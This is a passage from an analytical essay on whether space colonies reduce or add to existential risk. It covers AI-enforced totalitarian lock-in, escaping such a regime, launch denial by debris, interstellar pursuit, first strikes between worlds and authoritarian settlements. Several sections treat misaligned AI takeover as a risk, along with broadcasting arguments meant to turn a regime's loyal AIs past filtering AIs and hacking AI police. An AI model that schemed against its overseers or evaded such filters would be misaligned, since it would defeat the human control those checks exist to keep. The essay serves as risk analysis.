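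Rulers wouldn't need all of this on the first day. MacAskill describes a government that secures ten years in power, uses them to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the rulers get better at staying in power. If their chance of falling stays at 10% per stage, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and they eventually fall. If the chance starts at 10% and halves with each stage, they have an 81% chance of never falling. People who want to escape or overthrow such a regime would do best to act early.

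Totalitarian lock-in may never happen. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, gives it somewhat lower priority than the most pressing risks because it would take "multiple unlikely steps". A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world before it could entrench itself. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI, but that power could be an alliance of democracies. Voters might also use the same technology to protect basic rights.

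### Why a free society elsewhere would matter

Foreign countries have ended some regimes that citizens could not overthrow themselves. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost the war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously "richer and happier". No foreign country could defeat or discredit a world government, so Caplan worries that people who want such a government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about a worse one.

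If a permanent tyranny ruled everyone on Earth, a colony beyond its reach would keep humanity as a whole from being locked in. People there could still hold elections and change their minds, and if they prospered, their descendants could found more free societies.

How much this achieves depends on how powerful the colony becomes. Finnveden and colleagues say that values are locked in globally when all powerful actors hold values from a narrow set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A thousand free farmers on Mars wouldn't be powerful, so the regime could still settle nearly everything else in the Solar System and decide how people there lived. In the formula, the farmers count as an escape because somebody is free, even though they would have preserved very little of humanity's future beyond their own freedom.

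Finnveden and colleagues name alien civilisations as the main exception to their argument, since aliens might already be as strong as the regime when it first met them. A human colony could be an exception for the same reason if it had grown undisturbed for long enough.

The regime's advisers can work this out too. Finnveden and colleagues list leaving among the few things a dominant regime would need to control. Anyone who got away could build a civilisation that eventually threatened the regime. A regime can tolerate complaints or unusual religions as long as its machines stay loyal, but it can't be as tolerant of an emigrant ship.

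### If the regime comes first

If a regime gains control of Earth before anyone has founded a colony, it owns the launch sites, rocket factories and fuel, so would-be settlers have almost nothing to bargain with.

A global totalitarian regime could afford to use AI to watch its subjects. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. The cost of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a thousandfold fall would reduce the total to less than 1% of the world's present output. But to prevent a colony, the regime would need to watch only the people who could build and launch a large rocket. If there are a million of them, this would cost $88 billion a year at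 the 2022 price, around a tenth of what the United States spends on its armed forces.

The settlers' only defence is secrecy, and a colony is hard to hide. Preparing one would take thousands of people years, and anyone within a hundred kilometres could see the launch. Secrecy might be easier for people who already work in space. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum is only about 20% sure that a company could disguise the beginnings of a huge solar power project as asteroid mining, and expects that the disguise wouldn't work for long. A secret settlement would also have to hide passengers and food.

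The regime might found colonies itself. Finnveden and colleagues see no reason why lock-in couldn't spread across the galaxy if each expedition carried a copy of the same loyal AI. A Martian city founded this way might make its own chips, outlive a disaster on Earth and easily pass Musk's test. It would protect both the species and the regime, but it adds nothing to s for this threat because its people wouldn't govern themselves.

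### Whether anyone could close off space

A powerful group that did not yet control the whole Earth might try to leave first and then stop others from following. It could conceivably do this by filling the space just above the atmosphere with debris. Fin Moorhouse studies this possibility in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

His model treats a rocket as someone running across a motorway. If C is the number of fatal collisions to expect during the climb, the chance of getting through is

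e⁻ᶜ.

At present C is about 0.0000005, or one lost rocket in two million launches. Satellites might collide by accident, and the fragments might hit other satellites in a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. Moorhouse's pessimistic estimate of C in this case is 0.25. At that value, 78% of launches would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more. So an accidental chain reaction would destroy satellites but would not trap people on Earth.

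Someone who spread debris on purpose could do much worse. With a C of 10, one rocket in 22,000 gets through, so it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of one success. Moorhouse writes that 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized particles, or about 40 Starship flights, would be enough to reach a C of 10. That seems ten times too low, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes. His formula gives 0.17 expected collisions per million kilograms of debris, so ten collisions need about 59 million kilograms, or 59,000 tonnes. That is nearly 400 flights, and about thirty times the mass of all the payloads that rockets put into orbit in 2024.

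Even that amount assumes that every particle destroys the rocket it hits. Moorhouse expects the amount needed to be 10 to 1,000 times larger. Rockets could also carry shields. A fast grain shatters into a cloud when it hits a thin sheet of metal, and a second wall can absorb the cloud. The International Space Station has survived for more than two decades with shields of this type. Fine debris also falls back to Earth, so somebody would have to keep replacing it. Other countries would see the launches and could bomb the launch sites.

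A base on the Moon would be safer from bombs, and lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a tenth of the energy needed to put it into orbit from Earth. But rock thrown toward Earth would swing past and fly back out. To settle into a low orbit, it would have to skim the atmosphere ten or twenty times over three to six months, and sand can't be steered to do that. Moorhouse thinks the method probably wouldn't work.

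He told a reader of his research summary, *Could space debris block access to outer space*, that deliberate debris now seems to him "much less of a big deal" than he had expected. The summary also says that there may be better ways to stop launches, since armed forces already study how to shoot down missiles as they climb. A regime with such weapons would not need debris to block launches, and one that ruled all of Earth could also stop a launch by arresting the crew.

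If a colony already existed, debris would stop both supply ships and warships from leaving Earth. A colony that depended on supplies from Earth would die, but an independent one would be protected from the regime's warships until the debris came down, provided that the regime had no shipyards in space.

### A colony that still needs supplies

A regime can take control of a dependent colony without sending soldiers. Like any government on Earth, it has power over the colony's flights, spare parts and software, and it can also threaten the colonists' relatives. It could offer to continue deliveries if the colony accepted AI officials and police. The colonists might see this as a humiliating bargain that would last only until they could grow enough food, but AI police loyal to the regime would stay even after that.

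The colonists' best defence would be large stores, because a young regime might fall before the stores ran out. If the regime has a 10% chance each year of collapsing or splitting, a colony with four years' supplies has a 34% chance of outlasting it, and one with ten years' supplies has a 65% chance. Stores would be nearly useless against an entrenched regime. If it has already replaced its officials with AI and the annual chance is only 0.1%, even ten years' supplies give the colony about a 1% chance.

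The colonists could also stall by obeying in public while they built the factories they still lacked. This has worked for people under human inspectors, who lose focus, take bribes and don't work around the clock. AI inspectors inside the colony would make it much harder, so the colonists would have to finish before the inspectors arrived, probably within one or two launch windows.

### An independent colony around the same Sun

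Once colonists can make everything they need, the regime has to attack or threaten them to gain control, and threats may be enough. A ruler can accept the colonists' surrender, send a governor and claim victory, whereas a misaligned AI might have no use for their surrender. A threat to puncture a few domes would be credible, and a colony that decides such matters by vote might well choose to surrender, which counts as capture in the formula.

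The colonists could threaten to strike back, but weapons powerful enough to deter a regime on Earth would be a new danger to everyone there. They could also offer a treaty. MacAskill describes how two powers might use AI to bind themselves to one. They would agree that all their military and police machines must obey the treaty, and each would inspect the other's machines to check. A regime could promise never to attack Mars, and Mars could promise never to arm itself or interfere on Earth. This might be a weak colony's safest option, but people on Earth would lose their last possible ally for as long as the treaty held, which could be forever. The inspections would also require methods for determining an AI's goals that nobody has yet.

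Without a treaty, the colony has to become harder to capture every decade, even as the regime tries to grow stronger too. With a constant 2% chance of capture each year, the colony would almost certainly fall within a few centuries. But if that chance halves every twenty years, because the colony is growing and digging deeper shelters, it has about a 55% chance of staying free forever.

The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that somebody could gain lasting control of humanity's future at three stages of this race: by dominating Earth, by dominating the Sun's energy, or by reaching most of the galaxy's stars before anyone else. The writer guesses that the first contest will determine about 70% of the outcome, the second about 30%, and the third almost none. The reasoning behind these guesses bears on where colonists might be safe.

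The second contest would be over who builds a Dyson swarm, and a small lead would grow quickly. In one model, someone who started four years late would need about 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up, for example $40 billion to match $500 million. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

A regime that had just won Earth would probably win this contest as well, for the same reasons that favour an AI with a planet's industry. But a weaker group could win by starting first, while the rulers of Earth were busy with each other, and a colony that already had factories in space would be a serious contender. If it won, it might be safe from Earth and able to act against the regime, but it would also control most of the energy in the Solar System without anyone on Earth having voted for it. One reader of the post doubted that anybody could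 build so much in secret, since hardly any of the technology exists. Radiation and the difficulty of sending power between planets would also make permanent control harder.

### Bound for another star

Settlers who gave up on the Solar System might head for another star. The nearest is 4.2 light-years away, so at a tenth of the speed of light the trip would take 42 years, ignoring the time to speed up and slow down. Pursuers travelling twice as fast would take 21 years, so they would arrive first if they left less than 21 years after the settlers.

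In general, if the star is d light-years away and the settlers and pursuers travel at fractions v and w of the speed of light, the settlers need a head start of

d(1/v − 1/w) years.

| Pursuers' speed | Their journey | Head start the settlers need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of light speed | 21 years | 21 years |
| 0.5 of light speed | 8.4 years | 33.6 years |
| 0.9 of light speed | 4.7 years | 37.3 years |
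| Almost light speed | 4.2 years | 37.8 years |

A regime would therefore have decades to invent a faster ship. Choosing a more distant star would give it even longer. If the star is ten times as far away, every number in the second and third columns is ten times as large, and the regime has up to 378 years to find a way to overtake the settlers. The settlers gain more from extra speed than from extra distance, but carrying people makes their ship slower. The regime could send small robots, which need no air and which it could accept losing.

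The pursuers could attack before the settlers arrive. If they leave ten years later at twice the speed, they catch up in year twenty, about halfway to the star. A one-kilogram object would then hit the settlers' ship with as much energy as 100,000 tonnes of TNT. But the pursuers would first have to find the ship. If the settlers had shut down their engines and then, undetected, changed their sideways speed by one kilometre per second, after ten years they would be more than 300 million kilometres from where the regime expected them. Hiding would be harder at the end of the journey, because the regime can guess their destination and a ship braking from such a speed would probably be very bright.

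A ship that relied on lasers in the Solar System for propulsion might be unable to stop at its destination. The Forum writer imagines one rival sending a ship to a nearby star while the other builds collectors around the Sun. The second rival could block the beam that the ship needed for braking. Settlers who carried their own fuel would avoid this but travel more slowly. The writer notes that most experts think it would be extremely hard to make the trip in much less than a century.

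The settlers would still be vulnerable when they arrived. If they needed another twenty years to build defences, pursuers travelling at a fifth of light speed could leave as late as year 41 and still arrive before the defences were ready. Once the defences were built, the settlers' position might be much stronger. MacAskill suggests that defending a star system could plausibly be much easier than conquering it, even for a weaker group. In that case, whoever held a system could keep it indefinitely. He treats this as conditional because earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until attackers found ways around them.

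The Forum writer gives reasons to expect this one to last. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the defences as they were a century ago, and has to wait another century after a strike to learn whether it worked. By then the defenders may have rebuilt. They can surround their system with dust, which would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest, and they have a star's energy close at hand. The writer guesses that a defender needs only a fifth as much power as an attacker, or possibly a twentieth. On those figures, a young settlement with 1% of the regime's power would lose. It would need at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, to defend itself. The writer also expects attackers to have the advantage in the first couple of decades after anyone reaches a new system.

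A regime with plenty of time could reach other stars before refugees do. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. If the regime claimed them all, the ease of defending a star system would help the regime, because its loyal machines would already be there when refugees arrived. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration in AI progress, starts within ten years at more than one in three, and no settlers will be on their way to another star by then.

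The order of events therefore matters more to c than any single weapon does. Suppose that when a permanent regime takes power on Earth, there is an 85% chance that no independent colony exists, a 14% chance that one exists somewhere in the Solar System, and a 1% chance that settlers are already well on their way to another star. If settlers in the Solar System have a 30% chance of staying free and those in interstellar space have a 60% chance, then s is 0.15 and c is 0.68, so space dispersal removes about a twentieth of the danger. The value of s should be much smaller if the regime is expected in the 2030s, and much larger if it is expected in the 2200s.

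### Whether a free colony could liberate Earth

For people on Earth, a free colony is worth much more if it can help end the regime. It could try to do so by setting an example, broadcasting, offering asylum or using force.

The example of a Mars colony would influence Earth less than foreign examples influenced the Soviet Union. Life on Mars would probably be cramped and poor for a long time, so it might not make anyone on Earth envious. The party members Caplan describes could also act on their doubts because they ran the country, whereas people governed by AI officials could not. MacAskill thinks the citizens might not even be unhappy, because rulers could design new people, mostly AIs, to approve of their rule. Most of the population would then see any attempt to liberate them as an invasion.

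A colony's example could still influence the rulers, if they are human. MacAskill notes that a dictator might later decide to give up power or reconsider his values. But he also expects a world dictator to be unusually likely to be cruel. Such a ruler would never have to listen to an opposing view. A colony could at least offer one, and it might give a retiring dictator somewhere safe to live.

A Mars colony would have trouble broadcasting to ordinary people on Earth. For a simple FM radio to pick up a station on Mars at its average distance, the colony would need a 70-metre dish and a transmitter of roughly a billion watts, the output of a large power station. The regime could jam the signal with a local transmitter of a few thousand watts, or sell only radios that could not receive it. Listening would also be risky, because AI could monitor every home at once. People under past dictatorships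 listened to foreign stations partly because there were never enough police to watch everyone.

The colony might do better to address the regime's AIs. Finnveden and colleagues see little reason for a regime with truly loyal AI to censor anything, but they allow that some AIs might stay loyal only if they never encounter certain arguments. A colony could look for such arguments and transmit them. The regime could respond by training simpler AIs to recognise dangerous material and delete it before the others see it. The colonists would have to get their messages past these simpler AIs, and couldn't practise on a copy unless somebody had smuggled one out.

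Asylum could transform the lives of the refugees a colony took in, but it would hardly change Earth. If a colony took in 1,000 refugees at every launch window, it would need more than 170,000 years to take in 1% of the world's people. The regime would also have to let them go, or fail to notice them leaving. It might let them go to get rid of troublemakers, as Fidel Castro did in 1980 when he allowed about 125,000 Cubans to leave by boat. Asylum would have more effect in the regime's early years, while it still depended on human engineers. Losing a few hundred of the right people might delay its development of AI police, and those people would be just as valuable to the colony. The colonists would have to watch for spies among the refugees.

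Force is the least promising of the four options. If star systems are easy to defend, the regime could protect its own as well as the colony could. By the Forum writer's figures, liberators would need at least five times the regime's power. Destroying the seat of government wouldn't be enough, because the regime's AI would have copies all over the world. To destroy every copy, the liberators might have to bombard a planet with billions of people on it, most of them innocent, and the ruler could put the computers under hospitals.

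Hacking offers slightly more hope. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about a regime's military security is about computers, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to attacks that a more divided one would survive. If a billion AI policemen run the same program, one flaw might let an attacker disable them all at once. The colonists could spend centuries looking for such a flaw and would need to find only one. But the regime could put far more AIs to work on the same search and repair whatever they found. People on Earth would also have to be ready to take over the power stations and courts before the regime restored its backups.

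The colonists might outlast the regime. If it has a 0.1% chance each year of collapsing from an internal fault, it has an even chance of falling within about 700 years. When it fell, hardly anyone on Earth would know how to run an election or a free newspaper, and many people might try to put the old machines back in charge. Teachers and judges from a free colony could be more useful then than a fleet would have been before the collapse. They would need to arrive quickly, though, and the journey from Mars takes half a year.

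## How colonies could add to the same threats

A catastrophe can also begin in a colony. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) notes a recent increase in arguments that settling space would end badly. *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) concludes that spreading through the universe could make human extinction more likely. In *Risks of space colonization* (2021), Kovic still considers settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but thinks some of its risks could do more harm than all the good humanity might ever achieve. He wants rules in place before settlement begins and sees almost no recent progress toward them.

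Colonies could add risk by building dangerous AI where nobody can inspect it, giving worlds a reason to attack one another, or becoming tyrannies. The formula for the chance that everyone is lost leaves out these dangers because it assumes that colonies add no risk.

### Ten places to make the same mistake

Suppose that ten sites, on Earth and beyond, can each build advanced AI. Each has a 2% chance per decade of producing a misaligned AI capable of a takeover. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given decade is

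1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Over a century it is about 87%.

The forum user JordanStone (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole galaxy in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, adapting a graph from a talk by Toby Ord. With hundreds of millions of independent star systems, even a tiny risk from each makes it almost certain that one will eventually start a disaster that reaches all the others. JordanStone's list of such disasters includes superintelligence, which could remain a danger even if people elsewhere had learned to make it safe.

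A failure is nearly certain only if the risk never falls toward zero. If each of the ten sites halved its 2% risk every decade, the chance that any of them ever failed would be about 33%, which is still alarming but far from certain.

Settling more worlds helps humanity survive disasters that stay on one world, but it raises the risk from disasters that spread to all of them. Most worlds would face both kinds. In the table, each world has a 10% chance per century of a local disaster, such as an asteroid impact, and a 0.1% chance per century of starting one that destroys every world.

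| Number of worlds | Chance that every world has its own disaster | Chance that at least one starts a disaster that spreads | Chance that everyone is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |

With these numbers, three worlds are safest, and a hundred are hardly safer than one. Misaligned AI, however, is probably more likely to cause a disaster that spreads between worlds than one that stays on a single world. If each world has a 1% risk of a disaster that stays there and a 9% risk of one that spreads, adding a second world raises the total risk of losing every world from about 10% to about 17%.

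A misaligned AI would also find it easier to get from Mars to Earth than from Earth to Mars. NASA's fast data rates by laser are for transmissions to Earth, and Earth has plenty of the computing hardware that a small colony lacks.

The 18% figure assumes that the ten sites fail independently. If they all copied one laboratory's method, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one failure would fall toward 2%. The risk grows with the number of groups that can build advanced AI and answer to nobody else, so a count of ten could be too high. A farming village can't build a superintelligence, and a laboratory that moves from Earth to Mars doesn't increase the number of laboratories.

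Isolated colonies could be such groups. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) hopes that isolated settlements would survive a hostile AI, some of them with the help of their own superintelligences. Building each of those would risk creating another hostile AI.

Shared rules could offset the added risk from having more sites. If inspections cut each site's risk from 2% to 0.2% per decade, the ten sites together would have a risk of about 2%, the same as one uninspected site. If nine accepted inspection and one refused, the total would be almost 4%, and more than half of it would come from the site that refused.

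### Inspecting an AI project on another planet

JordanStone argues that to prevent galaxy-wide disasters, a government would have to know every way of causing one, observe anyone who might be trying, and have the power to stop them. JordanStone admits that this "basically" describes God and sounds authoritarian. An inspectorate for the Solar System could manage with less, because advanced AI needs a lot of hardware and electricity.

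As long as a colony buys its chips from Earth, officials can count them as they leave, but they can't count chips the colony makes in its own factory. The colony would need such a factory to remain an industrial society without Earth, so it would become hard to inspect at about the time it became a good refuge.

Satellites could detect the waste heat of a large data centre but might not be able to distinguish it from a metal smelter's, so someone would have to look inside. Inspectors from Earth could not make a surprise visit, because the colonists would see their ship coming for months. Inspectors who lived in the colony could visit any building unannounced, but they would depend on the colony for their air and their children's schooling, so a government that wanted to hide something could put a great deal of pressure on them.

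Meters on a colony's chips and power lines could help by reporting to Earth automatically. If a meter stopped reporting, people on Earth would know within minutes that something was wrong, but not whether it was an accident. Unless inspectors already lived in the colony, it would take at least six months to get someone there to check.

Inspection also seems to conflict with isolation. A colony that cuts its link to Earth is safer from Earth's AI, but nobody on Earth can tell what it is building. The colony could solve part of this problem by having a radio transmitter but no receiver. It could then send meter readings and inspectors' reports to Earth, and an AI on Earth could not use radio to get into its systems. But the inspectors would receive no instructions or news from home, so few people would want the job.

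Colonists would have just as much reason to inspect Earth, which will have most of the chips and researchers for a long time. They would probably refuse strict limits on their own AI if laboratories on Earth accepted none. An agreement would be much easier to reach before any colony could build advanced AI, because the colonists would be giving up a capability they didn't yet have.

### Whether worlds would strike first

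The writer Forrest Landry thinks that a Mars colony would lead to war. The forum user Remmelt (2023) shared Landry's argument as *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*. Landry argues that slow communication would make the cultures and technologies of Earth and Mars diverge until neither planet could keep track of the weapons the other might have. Each would know only that it had no defence and that the other could destroy it without warning. Landry concludes that one of them will "for sure" strike first.

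Readers disputed nearly every step. One pointed out that each planet would hear of the other's public inventions within about 22 minutes, and that a secret weapon would stay secret only until a spy found it, as on Earth. Another argued that a planet could see an attacking fleet coming and prepare, which would remove the advantage of striking first. A third replied that one ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys from far away, too many for any defence to stop.

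The disagreement is mostly about how likely a first strike is to succeed. Suppose that a successful strike removes the threat and a failed one leads to the attacker's ruin. A world whose strike would succeed 95% of the time runs a 5% risk by attacking. If it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the other world will attack first, striking looks safer than waiting. If hidden weapons or good defences cut the chance of success to 20%, it would have to be more than 80% sure of an attack before striking looked safer. Landry's conclusion requires both an almost perfect weapon and deep mistrust, and he is certain that both would exist.

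A young colony would also be much weaker than Earth. With 10,000 people, it could not disarm a planet of eight billion, so attacking first would be suicidal. People on Earth could destroy the colony but would have little reason to fear it. The dangerous period would come when the colony was strong enough to frighten them but still weak enough for them to destroy. A colony that strong might also be able to help Earth recover from a catastrophe, so keeping it small to avoid this period would mean giving up much of its value.

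AI could make the fear worse by limiting the time to act. If people on Earth believed that a laboratory on Mars was a year from building a superintelligence, some would want to destroy the laboratory first. A missile would take months to arrive, so they would have to launch it months before the project was finished, while the evidence was still uncertain. But those months would also give both sides time to negotiate, and Earth could still divert the missile.

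### Space weapons and reasons for war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a broader case against expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020), which inspired Torres before it was published. In a passage that Rendall quotes, Deudney compares a settled Solar System to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He also warns that beams from giant lasers could cross the inner Solar System about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth.

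How strong a laser beam is when it reaches Mars depends heavily on the size of the laser's mirror. With a ten-metre mirror, a billion-watt laser's beam would be far weaker than sunlight there. With a one-kilometre mirror, the beam would be about 550 metres wide at Mars and seven times as strong as sunlight. A hundred such lasers aimed at one town would be a serious weapon. Deudney's warning is therefore physically reasonable, although a mirror that size would be hard to hide and easy to damage. He also says that the distances in the outer Solar System and beyond would prevent such rapid attacks.

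Torres expects settlers to become different species as they adapt to different worlds, and to develop their own languages, governments and religions. They would find it increasingly hard to understand one another's intentions. They might also have terrible weapons, including redirected asteroids, which an excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018) calls "planetoid bombs". A rocky asteroid 100 metres across, hitting at 20 km per second, would release as much energy as about 60 million tonnes of TNT, more than the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. Torres wants people to delay settlement as long as possible, according to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a commentary on the academic version of the argument.

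The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends settlement against Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), objecting that Torres treats Mars and distant galaxies as if they posed the same problem. He writes that delays of minutes or hours are trivial, and that nothing suggests a Mars colony would produce a new species and a deadly war. He thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a conflict between stars, and that nobody would cross such distances to steal resources while billions of stars were undefended.

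Ćirković also argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so beings who no longer evolve that way would probably be more peaceful. This argument addresses greed and inherited aggression better than it addresses fear. Thomas Hobbes, whose ideas Torres draws on, thought that people without a common ruler may attack one another simply because none of them feels safe. An AI without aggressive instincts could reason the same way, since it can't achieve its goals if somebody destroys it.

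In another reply, Ćirković says he expects fanatics to spread dangerous ideas by radio or self-reproducing software instead of sending fleets, and defences against such things to improve. That may prevent a war of conquest, but it is less comforting when the threat is AI, because a misaligned AI could spread in the same way.

He is more persuasive about the harm that preventing war could do. Cultures and bodies could also diverge on Earth, where enemies are much closer together. If diversity itself is the danger, a government would have to suppress it everywhere, and he thinks the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could answer that people on Earth can at least share a government, which would be much harder to maintain between planets.

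Rendall thinks distance takes away both the means and the motive for war. Weapons that take a long time to arrive give the target time to prepare. Countries also need something to fight about, and Bolivia and Bhutan have too little to do with each other to go to war. Some scholars think barriers such as the Amazon helped keep South American countries at peace for the same reason.

This argument works well for settlements that have little contact with one another, but less well for a colony that trades with Earth, owes it money or competes with it for asteroids. The motive for peace that Rendall describes also disappears if one world learns that another is building a superintelligence, because the project could affect everyone, however little they trade.

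Having more settlements could also make it harder to identify an attacker, a problem the essay *Colder Wars* describes for wars between stars. Nuclear deterrence works partly because investigators can trace a bomb to the country that made it. But if someone pushes a comet toward a planet from the outer edge of the planet's own system, studying the comet shows only that it came from that system. The victim doesn't know whom to punish, so the threat of punishment no longer deters attackers.

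An attack would be harder to trace with ten inhabited worlds than with two, because the victim would have nine suspects instead of one. Someone might attack in the hope that the victim would blame another world. The essay calls pre-emptive strikes almost guaranteed, which is too strong, because it also says that defenders could dig deep shelters and use oceans to cool their lasers, and that it isn't clear which side would win. Shared telescopes that tracked every large object would make a secret attack harder and might be a good first subject for a treaty.

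### Who controls the air

Even a colony that avoids war could become a place nobody would want to preserve. The political scientist Julian Waller argues in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain* (2024) that early settlements are far more likely to be authoritarian than democratic. He expects them to begin as missions run by a chain of command, as ships and military bases are. The companies that build settlements are also hierarchical, and far from Earth they might govern people directly, as the British and Dutch East India Companies did.

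His third reason comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people in a badly run organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. Waller writes that there is "no exit in space", at least for permanent settlers in the coming decades, and that complaints can look like a danger to everyone when a mistake could kill the whole settlement.

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell edited several anthologies on liberty beyond Earth in the mid-2010s. According to Waller, they partly reflect libertarian ideas but still find that settlers would face hard limits on their freedom. A dissenter who damaged an airlock could kill hundreds of people, because conditions outside a settlement are what Cockell calls "instantaneously lethal". This danger would justify strict rules about airlocks, but a government could also use it as an excuse to be strict about everything else.

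Waller describes three forms that such a government might take:

- In a militarized settlement, everyone has a place in a chain of command.
- In an oligarchy, which he considers most likely, a small council of officers makes the decisions.
- Under vocational corporatism, each profession manages its own affairs and sends representatives to a central chamber.

Waller calls any government authoritarian if voters can't choose its leaders in competitive elections, so the term covers a well-run research station as well as a police state. His forecast is limited to settlements of tens to hundreds of people, while an independent industrial colony might need a million. But he expects the first arrangements to be hard to change, so the habits of a 50-person mission could shape the city that grows out of it.

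AI could make these mild forms of authoritarian rule much worse. Waller thinks rulers may have to share power because skilled workers, such as doctors and reactor engineers, are scarce and can bargain. Robots would weaken that bargaining power. He also notes that imprisoning people is very hard on a small settlement, which loses their work. AI guards and replacement workers would make it easier.

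Surveillance would be cheap too. At the 2022 price of computing that Finnveden and colleagues used, watching 10,000 colonists around the clock with AI would cost about $880 million a year, or less than $1 million after a thousandfold fall in price. The colony would already have many of the necessary sensors, because it has to monitor its air. Twenty people meeting in a storeroom of 200 cubic metres would raise its carbon dioxide by about 0.2 percentage points an hour. An ordinary safety sensor would detect the rise within minutes, and an AI could work out who was there from which doors people had used.

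### Designs that would make tyranny harder

Founders could start by dividing control of the air, giving each district its own air plant and elected crew. Ducts could let neighbours share air if a plant failed or its crew tried to shut it down. Suppose a would-be ruler needs to control all five of a colony's plants and has an independent 30% chance of gaining control of each. The chance of success is then about 0.24%. If the plants all run the same software and somebody in the central office can update it, the chance rises back to about 30%. The crews therefore need simple manual controls that work without a network.

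Dividing control would still leave each crew able to threaten its own district, and five small plants are harder to maintain than one large one. Storing oxygen in people's homes would reduce the power of both crews and rulers. A person needs about 25 kg of oxygen a month, which is not much to store, but they also need equipment to remove carbon dioxide, because it would become dangerous before the lack of oxygen did.

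Colonists could leave a settlement more easily if there were several within driving distance of one another and each promised to accept people who left the others. A ruler who treated engineers badly would then lose them to a neighbour. This gives colonists a reason to build several independent settlements on Mars, even though there would be more places to inspect.

Waller advises planners to decide in advance how leaders will hand over power, who has authority over whom and how ordinary residents will have a say. He doubts that charters written before departure would last long. Separate air plants might last longer, because a ruler can suspend a constitution overnight but would need months of visible construction to connect five air systems to one switch.

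Preventing secret AI projects calls for more surveillance, which could conflict with protecting liberty. The conflict is smaller if inspectors watch machines instead of people. They could count chips, meter electricity and visit factories without recording conversations. Air sensors could measure carbon dioxide without storing a history of who had been in each room. These limits on surveillance would need protection from the colony's own government, which could cite each equipment failure as an emergency that justified lifting them.

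### Which danger matters most for each threat

For **sudden takeover**, the main danger is that a colony gives people another place to build a misaligned AI. When p is 10%, s is 0.5 and c is 0.95, a colony lowers the chance that everyone is lost by only 0.25 percentage points a century. A colony with a 2% chance per decade of producing such an AI has an 18% chance of doing so over a century. It would have to be about eighty times safer to avoid doing more harm than good. The comparison is less unfavorable to colonies if people on Earth would build the same AI anyway, because the colony would then often build it after Earth already had.

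Fear of other worlds adds most to the risk of **gradual disempowerment**, even if nobody ever attacks. A colony that keeps people in charge of its factories and defences will grow more slowly than a rival that hands them to AI. It may accept this if it trusts the rival, but if it expects an attack, it will probably automate as well, and its leaders will call anyone who objects a danger to the colony. Treaties and inspections could therefore help people keep control of their own affairs as well as prevent war.

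War is also the main way colonies could worsen **misuse for mass harm**. An unarmed colony is a low-priority target, but a colony with asteroid-moving engines or its own missiles might be one of the first places an enemy attacked. If this raised c from 0.2 to 0.5, with s at 0.5, the colony would remove a quarter of the danger instead of two fifths. Secret laboratories would be a smaller worry in one respect, because a pathogen that escaped on Mars would still be a six-month voyage from Earth. But people could get around that protection by deliberately sending the pathogen to Earth in a sealed capsule.

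For **totalitarian lock-in**, tyranny within the colony matters most, because it can stop the colony from being a refuge even if Earth does nothing. In the earlier example, s was 0.15, c was 0.68, and settlers removed about a twentieth of the danger. If half of the colonies that would otherwise count had become tyrannies by the time a permanent regime took over Earth, s would fall to 0.075 and the benefit would halve. The tyrannical colonies' rulers might welcome an alliance with Earth's regime, which could sell them better surveillance systems and return anyone who escaped.
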